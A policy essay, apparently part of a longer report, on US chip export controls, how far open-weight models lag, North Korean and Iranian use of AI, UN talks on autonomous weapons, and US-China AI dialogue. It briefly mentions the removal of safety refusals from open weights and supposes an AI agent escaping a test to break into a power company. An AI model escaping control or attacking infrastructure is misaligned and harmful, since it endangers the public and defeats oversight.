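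The bureau ranks chips by "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023 the main limit for data-centre chips has been 4,800.

The first controls, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips, left most of their computing power intact and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The bureau closed that loophole a year later, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

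| Date | Change | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips and for chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, and for some model weights | None, because the bureau never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter, until Trump reversed it in July |
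| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The largest relaxation of the chip controls began in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. Under the January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list anyone in Iran, North Korea and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.

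The strictness of US export controls depends partly on China, which can withhold exports of its own. China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and missiles. In October 2025, just after the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own, China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. Each government then suspended its new measure for a year in exchange for the other doing the same, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*. The Commerce Department has since extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027.

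### Renting and smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts the systems that shops and social media use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, though American companies there are mostly exempt.

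"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s reach that score. Meta's training run would have taken more than four and a half years on that many chips. But 760 H200s, which have the same score, could run 47 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each copy can serve many users at once. The limit therefore restricts training much more than use. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

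Nobody outside the trade knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). House Democrats are investigating whether officials mishandled a case of suspected diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

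Estimates of how many chips are smuggled differ widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips needing over 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that would be around a million H100s. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, and it may cover several years. Even 140,000 chips would be enough for almost nine clusters the size of Meta's, if they all went into such clusters.

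### How far behind the open models are

The chip controls aim to keep China behind in AI. Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, so how far open-weight models trail the best models is a rough measure of how far behind China is. It is a better measure of how far behind the models that North Korea and Iran can download are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its benchmark score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

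| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Other studies suggest that overall scores understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with secret ones. Companies can train models on public questions, on purpose or by accident. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer.

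Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4–7 months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of 6–10 months for most of 2025. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as an American model released less than seven months earlier. The network had no defenders, so the test shows less about attacks on a well-guarded target. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, though "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

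### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

People who think the chip controls work point to Chinese companies' shortage of compute. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). American companies also run short of chips, so one episode proves little, but unlike Moonshot they can legally order the best ones.

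Critics reply that the controls led China to learn to manage without American chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip, made in China, was more advanced than American officials had expected, and it now sells its own AI chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, far fewer chips than Meta used, and its engineers found ways around the slow connections between them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company has billions of dollars at stake, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

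China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national fund for it in 2014. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Trump allowed its sale. They were apparently willing to accept worse chips for a while to depend less on the United States. The controls probably strengthened that policy, but China would have pursued it anyway.

China's three-month lag does not settle the dispute, because nobody knows how long it would have been without the controls. China might have been level with the United States, or ahead. The controls also had large gaps, since Chinese companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and rent better chips abroad until late 2026.

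One way to keep up with few chips is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Skill matters too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, from a newsletter on open models, says the simplest explanation for how such a small Chinese model can match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The same newsletter expects the gap to depend more on money than on ability in the long run (Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026).

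Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which is what a shortage of chips limits most directly. If two countries have equally good models but one has a fifth as many chips as the other, it can run only a fifth as many copies. In a war, that could matter more than a three-month difference in model quality. The controls have probably limited how much AI China can use more than they have limited the quality of its best model. The limit on use is what matters to people who want the United States to widen its lead before it negotiates.

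The chip controls may also have had the side effect of giving Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. Krywko points out that a company short of chips gains from doing this, because other organisations can then run the model on their own hardware. If so, denying chips to China has helped to supply North Korea and Iran with models.

### What North Korea has shown and what outsiders have confirmed

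On 29 October 2026 Kim Jong Un attended a drone exhibition, where he called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and said that putting advanced AI into unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to the state news agency KCNA (AsiaOne, 2026, *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use*). State media had earlier reported that Kim ordered mass production of attack drones in November 2024 and watched tests of versions with AI in March 2025. In September 2026 they reported that he had toured weapons factories and called for more AI and automation (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*).

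All of this is propaganda in the sense that the government chose what to show and foreigners could not inspect it. The photographs still show racks of small attack drones, a drone hitting a vehicle, and what analysts took to be a new stealth drone. They cannot show whether software or a human pilot steered the drone that hit the vehicle, because both would look the same from outside.

North Korea's experience of drone warfare is better established. South Korean intelligence says that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia fight Ukraine, and Russia and North Korea have both acknowledged that North Korean troops fought in the war. These soldiers have seen how drones cope with jamming, which they probably could not have learned at a research institute in Pyongyang.

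North Korean scientists also publish research on AI. In 2024 Hyuk Kim, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, reviewed their papers and found work on face masks during the pandemic, nuclear reactor safety, surveillance and war games. Some of the scientists had worked with researchers in China. The war-game study used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The papers show that North Korean scientists know the standard methods, but not that the army uses them.

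North Korea's best-documented use of AI is in hacking and fraud. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to look for experts on the country, read up on known software flaws and draft messages that might trick people into giving up their passwords. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans with false identities had used Claude to get remote jobs at large American companies and then to do the work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. A United Nations panel had earlier estimated that such workers earned North Korea $250–600 million a year.

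These reports rest on the companies' own records, which outsiders cannot see, and the companies have an interest in appearing vigilant. But American prosecutors have separately charged people who helped North Koreans get such jobs. It is much less clear how much AI has increased North Korea's income. The largest known North Korean theft, of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, followed years of successful hacking, and there is no public evidence that it depended on AI.

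### What Iran has shown and what outsiders have confirmed

Iran has far more experience building drones than North Korea. Its Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that the crew enters before launch, so it needs no AI to hit a power station. Most estimates of its cost are between $20,000 and $50,000.

Iranian media claim more than this. In July 2023 they said that the Abu Mahdi, an anti-ship cruise missile, used AI. In January 2025 the news agency Tasnim, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, reported that the army had received 1,000 drones capable of "autonomous flight". Outsiders have confirmed neither claim, and the second may not involve AI, since an ordinary autopilot can also fly a drone without a pilot.

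Wreckage from Ukraine is more reliable evidence. Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Shahed in 2022 and identified 52 components, 40 of them from American companies, even though American law bans nearly all such exports to Iran. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists reported finding a Jetson Orin board and a camera in a newer version that Russia had fired. Because the design is Iranian, the find shows how easily Iran's forces could add the same equipment. It does not prove that they have it, since Russia now makes and modifies its own Shaheds.

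Iranian hackers use commercial models much as North Koreans do. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the government-backed hackers it tracked, and used it to research defence experts and write deceptive messages. In October 2024 OpenAI described a group linked to the Revolutionary Guards that had asked ChatGPT about the devices that control water systems and factories. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group little it could not have found elsewhere. The models have improved greatly since, so that judgement may no longer hold.

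### What American restraint at the frontier would change

**Training frontier models.** Neither North Korea nor Iran is known to have trained a frontier model, and an American pause would not help them to do so. North Korea could afford the chips, since the Bybit theft would have paid for Meta's 16,000 more than three times over, but it would also have to smuggle them in, keep them running and find people with the experience to use them. Fear of China is a reason for America to keep building frontier models, but fear of North Korea or Iran is not, because neither has a rival model at this level.

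North Korea could still steal a frontier model, since its hackers are good at theft and a model is a file they could copy. There is no public evidence that it has done so. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export some model weights, but this would not have prevented theft. Restraint would make the United States slightly safer in this respect, because North Korea could not steal stronger models that American companies had not built.

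**Running open-weight models.** American restraint could have a real downside here. North Korea and Iran can already download good models, and those models can't be recalled. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given. AISI says that people with the weights can often remove the refusals a developer trained into a model. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost an estimated $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the American models.

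Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their own software before attackers have anything as good. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Suppose the lag in cybersecurity is six months and open models keep improving at their present pace. The lag would disappear in six months if American companies stopped improving their models, or in a year if they continued at half speed. After that, attackers and defenders would have equally good models.

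Those calculations assume that Chinese companies would not slow down too. They might slow down if they depend on distillation or copy American ideas, and a pause would then also limit what North Korea could download. They can also hold back for their own reasons. Z.ai eventually published the weights of GLM-5.3, but it delayed doing so to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

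A lead in AI is also useful only if people install security fixes. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A stronger American model might have found the flaws sooner, but it could not have delivered the update faster. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer think it is possible to keep such abilities from malicious users, and want organisations to prepare.

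American frontier models are therefore part of the defence at this tier, along with faster updates, backups and checks on job applicants. The United States could keep that defence and still restrain itself by giving trusted defenders access to a powerful model and delaying its release to everyone else. Closer checks on customers would make American models less useful to North Korean fraudsters, who would then have to settle for open ones.

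Pausing frontier AI development would have almost no effect on the narrow AI used in drones. North Korea and Iran can improve their drones whether or not an American company trains a larger model, because the software is small and the boards that run it cost a few hundred dollars. So many robots and cameras use these boards that export controls can raise the price but hardly cut off the supply.

Armies also defend against Shahed drones without frontier models. They use radar, jamming, guns and missiles, and increasingly cheap drones that ram other drones. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, while the Patriot missile that might otherwise be used costs about $4 million. Some of these interceptors use narrow AI to follow their target, so an American ban on all military AI would weaken the defence against Shaheds, but a limit on training frontier models would not.

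## Negotiating rules for autonomous weapons

The cheap software that steers drones is also the subject of the oldest international talks on military AI, which governments have held at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Project Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer decides on every strike it recommends. Since the talks began, armies have started trying out autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

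### Where the definition draws the line

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' talks in Geneva, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This wording determines which weapons any later rule would cover.

Suppose a pilot flies a drone towards a tank and marks it on the screen, and software follows the tank after jamming cuts the link. The definition excludes this drone because the pilot chose the target. If the pilot instead tells the drone to search a forest for tanks, the definition includes it because the software chooses. Groups of targets are harder to classify. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final wording in a transcribed UN session in September 2026. He said that a particular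 formation counts as a specific target if soldiers have picked it out themselves, but a whole category does not. The definition therefore excludes a drone that a commander sends against "that convoy" but includes one sent against "enemy vehicles in this valley".

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one morning's debate, shows delegates arguing over small changes in wording. Israel and Greece wanted to add "with lethal force". Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant only to injure. Some delegations thought the operator should settle the moment or circumstances of the attack as well as the target. A tank that is alone when the pilot marks it may be next to a bus an hour later. China replied that armies have used weapons set off by their victims since the First World War, and nobody can know in advance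 when those will explode, so the change would cover many weapons that are not autonomous.

China had earlier proposed a much narrower definition. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that could learn new behaviour by themselves. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so China would have given up almost nothing under the ban.

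In den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on purpose. A government therefore cannot exempt an attack drone by saying its main job is reconnaissance. But a definition based on capability also covers weapons that armies have relied on for decades, which gives their governments a reason to keep the rules weak. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) lists several, including the Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

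### What armies already use

Ukraine made over two million drones in 2024, and human pilots steered most of them by radio. Jamming breaks the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres of flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that software that takes over the steering at this point raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to install such software, whatever diplomats in Geneva decide.

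Most of these drones only follow a target that a pilot has chosen, so they fall outside the definition. A few seem to choose targets themselves. In 2023 the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had attacked targets without human involvement, on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose its own targets. In 2021 United Nations investigators wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but they did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets.

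Companies want to advertise their products, and Ukrainian intelligence wants to draw attention to Russian weapons. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried a computer suited to autonomous attack, but not whether a person approved its last strike. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists who want a ban say that armies have sometimes used drones that strike independently but have not deployed them widely. These activists would gain from describing the problem as worse, so their account is probably about right.

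### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group produced 11 non-binding guiding principles.

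In 2023 the members told the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let the experts write rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. They met for only 30 days over the next three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains a definition, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible.

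States made concessions to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the next week's meeting. Human Rights Watch says in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States were among those that weakened the text. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" referred only to duties that states already had.

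Support for a treaty was growing. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. Campaigners counted 98 during the November conference, but that figure includes states that were only open to the idea.

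The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. On 21 November 2026 the members told the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the choice between a binding treaty and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now write a whole instrument and not just its elements, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

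### What the governments want

| Government or group | What it wants | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions, and freedom to choose its own methods of human control | Existing law is enough, and the weapons could reduce harm |
| United States | Voluntary standards and more time for experts | Experts have yet to work out how existing law applies |
| China | Rules that every member accepts, within the CCW | Rules should develop along with the technology |
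| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty | The laws of war did not foresee machines that choose targets |

The main legal dispute is over responsibility. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones to hunt for military vehicles and one of them destroys a family's van. The commander had good reason to trust the software, and the programmer was in another country, so perhaps nobody committed a crime. Supporters of a treaty think this leaves a gap, because the laws of war bind states and people but not machines, as In den Bosch told ThePrint. Russia and the United States answer that existing law already applies to whoever uses the weapon. They are right about the commander, who must not launch a weapon whose effects are impossible to limit. But existing law doesn't specify how much testing or supervision is enough, which a treaty could do.

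The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to go further than the experts' draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because software would struggle to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It would let autonomous weapons attack objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts contained the limit on objects, but negotiators removed it.

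Russia also fought over procedure. At the September meeting, it threatened to reopen the rules if campaign groups made accusations against member states, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Russia's opposition is unsurprising, since it uses drones every day in the war it is fighting. The United States has hardened its position. It voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but joined Russia in voting against one in 2025.

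China, which makes most of the world's small drones, welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", neither of which commits it to anything. As long as Russia and the United States object first, it will remain unclear whether China would sign a binding treaty.

### The Pentagon's policy and its new command

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon that then selects its targets without further human input. The directive does not say that a person must approve every attack, though many people read it that way.

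The directive controls such weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to approve them before development begins and again before troops receive them. The officials must be satisfied that tests show the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive imposes some restraint, but it is unilateral, and the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time provided it tells Congress.

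The department is also preparing to use these weapons on a much larger scale. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its drone efforts and aims for the command to start work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by DefenseScoop. The experts in Geneva will then have more than a year left to finish their text. By the time they finish, the command, a large organisation with its own budget and officers, may have an interest in opposing strict limits.

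### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's members have banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Few such weapons existed, though a Chinese company was offering one for sale at arms fairs, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser until the Pentagon cancelled it that month. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol.

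The ban has held for three decades, although it has no inspectors. No army is known to have equipped its troops with blinding lasers since, and the Chinese company stopped making its model. Lasers have still hurt people's eyes. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of injuring two American airmen with a laser, but China denied it. The protocol bans only lasers made to blind permanently, so armies can still use lasers to dazzle, measure distances and guide bombs.

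The ban on blinding lasers bound every leading rival. All of them kept to it, and none seems to have been worse off. But armies gave up very little, because a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Autonomous drones are far more useful than blinding lasers, so states would be more tempted to cheat on a ban, and cheating would be almost impossible to detect.

Coe and Vaynman's condition gives an idea of how much it matters. If a state can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one with a single software update, λ, the chance of completing the weapon in one round, is close to 1. The chance of catching unfinished work then makes no difference. If cheating also costs next to nothing, the condition becomes simply

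*S* ≥ *W* − *V*,

so a deal holds only if the two states together gain at least as much from it as the cheat would gain from the weapon. With *S* = 2, as in the earlier example, a weapon worth 6 to the cheat would sink the deal. A blinding laser, worth perhaps 0.1, would not. Even this is optimistic about drones, because the model assumes that the victim notices once the weapon exists.

Limits may work better when outsiders can see whether they are being followed. For example, a government could promise not to build armed ground robots without any radio receiver, or not to use autonomous weapons in cities. Such rules would still be hard to enforce in a war, but a violation would sometimes leave evidence.

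### Cluster bombs and landmines

Governments blocked by the consensus rule can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, and they have done so twice. Canada led talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, after CCW members had agreed only on weaker rules for landmines. The second treaty covered cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which don't explode on landing and kill people years later. Norway began separate talks on these weapons in 2007, a few months after CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

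Both treaties changed their members' behavior. Members of the cluster munitions treaty destroyed all 1.5 million munitions they had declared, which contained 179 million small bombs, and none is known to have used the weapon after joining. Members of the mine treaty destroyed over 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. They rose above 6,000 in 2024, largely because of newer wars.

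It is harder to tell whether the treaties restrained the powers that stayed out. Supporters can point to the United States, which has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991. President Clinton set a goal of joining the mine treaty by 2006, and in 2014 President Obama brought American policy into line with the treaty everywhere except Korea. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate and a lack of orders. By then, many banks and pension funds in member countries had refused to invest in companies that made them.

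The timing weakens part of this case. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused the halt. A campaign against mines was already under way and probably influenced both American policy and the treaty.

The United States also relaxed its restraints when the weapons seemed useful. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions within ten years, but it dropped the deadline in 2017, partly because of the threat from North Korea. President Biden sent cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, when ordinary shells were running short, and antipersonnel mines in November 2024. Hegseth scrapped Biden's limits on mines in December 2025. Russia never showed much restraint and has used both weapons throughout its invasion of Ukraine.

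| | Blinding lasers | Cluster munitions | Antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the United States, Russia and China bound? | Yes | No | No |
| Did members keep their restraint? | Yes | Yes, but one withdrew | Mostly, but five withdrew and Ukraine stopped complying |
| Were members worse off? | No sign of it | Perhaps Ukraine's neighbours, if Russia attacked | Ukraine probably was |

Russia's behaviour eventually led its neighbours to give up restraints they had accepted. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, saying that they needed mines to defend their borders against Russia, which was free to use them. Ukraine, a member of the mine treaty since 2006, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't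 allow.

This is strong evidence for the argument that restraint fails when rivals arm, at least for small states next to an aggressive large one. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and will have to replace some of them. Ukraine suffered more, because dense Russian minefields helped to stop its 2023 counteroffensive while its treaty obligations limited what it could lay in return. But the mine treaty never banned anti-tank mines, which accounted for much of those minefields' effect. More than 150 countries also remain members, though most of them have no neighbour like Russia.

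### A treaty without the great powers

The seven states could copy these examples if the new talks fail in 2028. Russia has called discussion in other forums "counterproductive". South Africa and South Korea, which are more sympathetic to rules, also warned in September against splitting the talks. Panama questioned whether another expert group that repeats the last ten years of discussion is worth the cost. Austria thought only negotiations with a clear aim would settle the remaining disagreements.

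A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably restrain the United States, Russia and China less than the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did. All three expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars, whereas American commanders could usually do without mines. Campaigners would also find it harder to shame governments into compliance. A child's lost leg shows what a mine does, and unexploded bomblets can often be traced to their source. But a drone strike leaves the same crater whether the drone or its pilot chose the target, so campaigners might never know which strikes to condemn.

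The treaty could still have some effect through trade and alliances. If its members included countries that make cameras, chips or drone software, they could refuse to supply these parts for autonomous weapons that target people. Allies that fight alongside the United States might also ask it not to bring such weapons on joint operations. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had mixed success with similar efforts. Germany, a member, did not stop American cluster shells for Ukraine from passing through its territory.

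## Restraint on frontier AI between the United States and China

A limit on frontier AI would need far fewer signatories than a treaty on autonomous weapons, because companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the leading models. The two governments have issued statements and set up ways to talk to each other, but neither has accepted any limit on the models its companies may build.

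### What the two governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little by promising this, because the United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022 and China was not known to want a machine that could launch missiles.

The promise also covers only the final decision. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide, but on the basis of a machine's mistake. Rendall and colleagues worry about this kind of reliance on AI in a crisis. They also warn that a nuclear power losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

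In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. Officials had already discussed AI a few days before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

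Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue that month, or any exchange of testing methods.

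The next day, Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not include this agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. Bessent did not define a major military action, so both countries could probably keep buying autonomous drones.

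All of these are confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misreading each other but do not limit their weapons. The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. An arms control agreement would have to set a limit, such as a maximum size for a training run.

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and prepare to retaliate. A call through the incident channel could clear up the mistake, but it would not stop the American company from training a more capable agent. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from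 the American defence secretary.

These measures may make a later limit easier to negotiate. They cannot show whether either country would keep one.

### The proposals to slow down and the replies

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Governments would need such methods before they could agree on a slowdown.

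Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In a second part, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for the leading American companies. They would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

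The waiting period is meant for a situation in which each model speeds up work on the next, so that progress outpaces testing. An American law would not bind Chinese companies. If they kept up their pace, a complete halt of 60 to 90 days would use up between two-thirds and nearly all of the American lead of about three months. Amodei's rule would use up less of the lead, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

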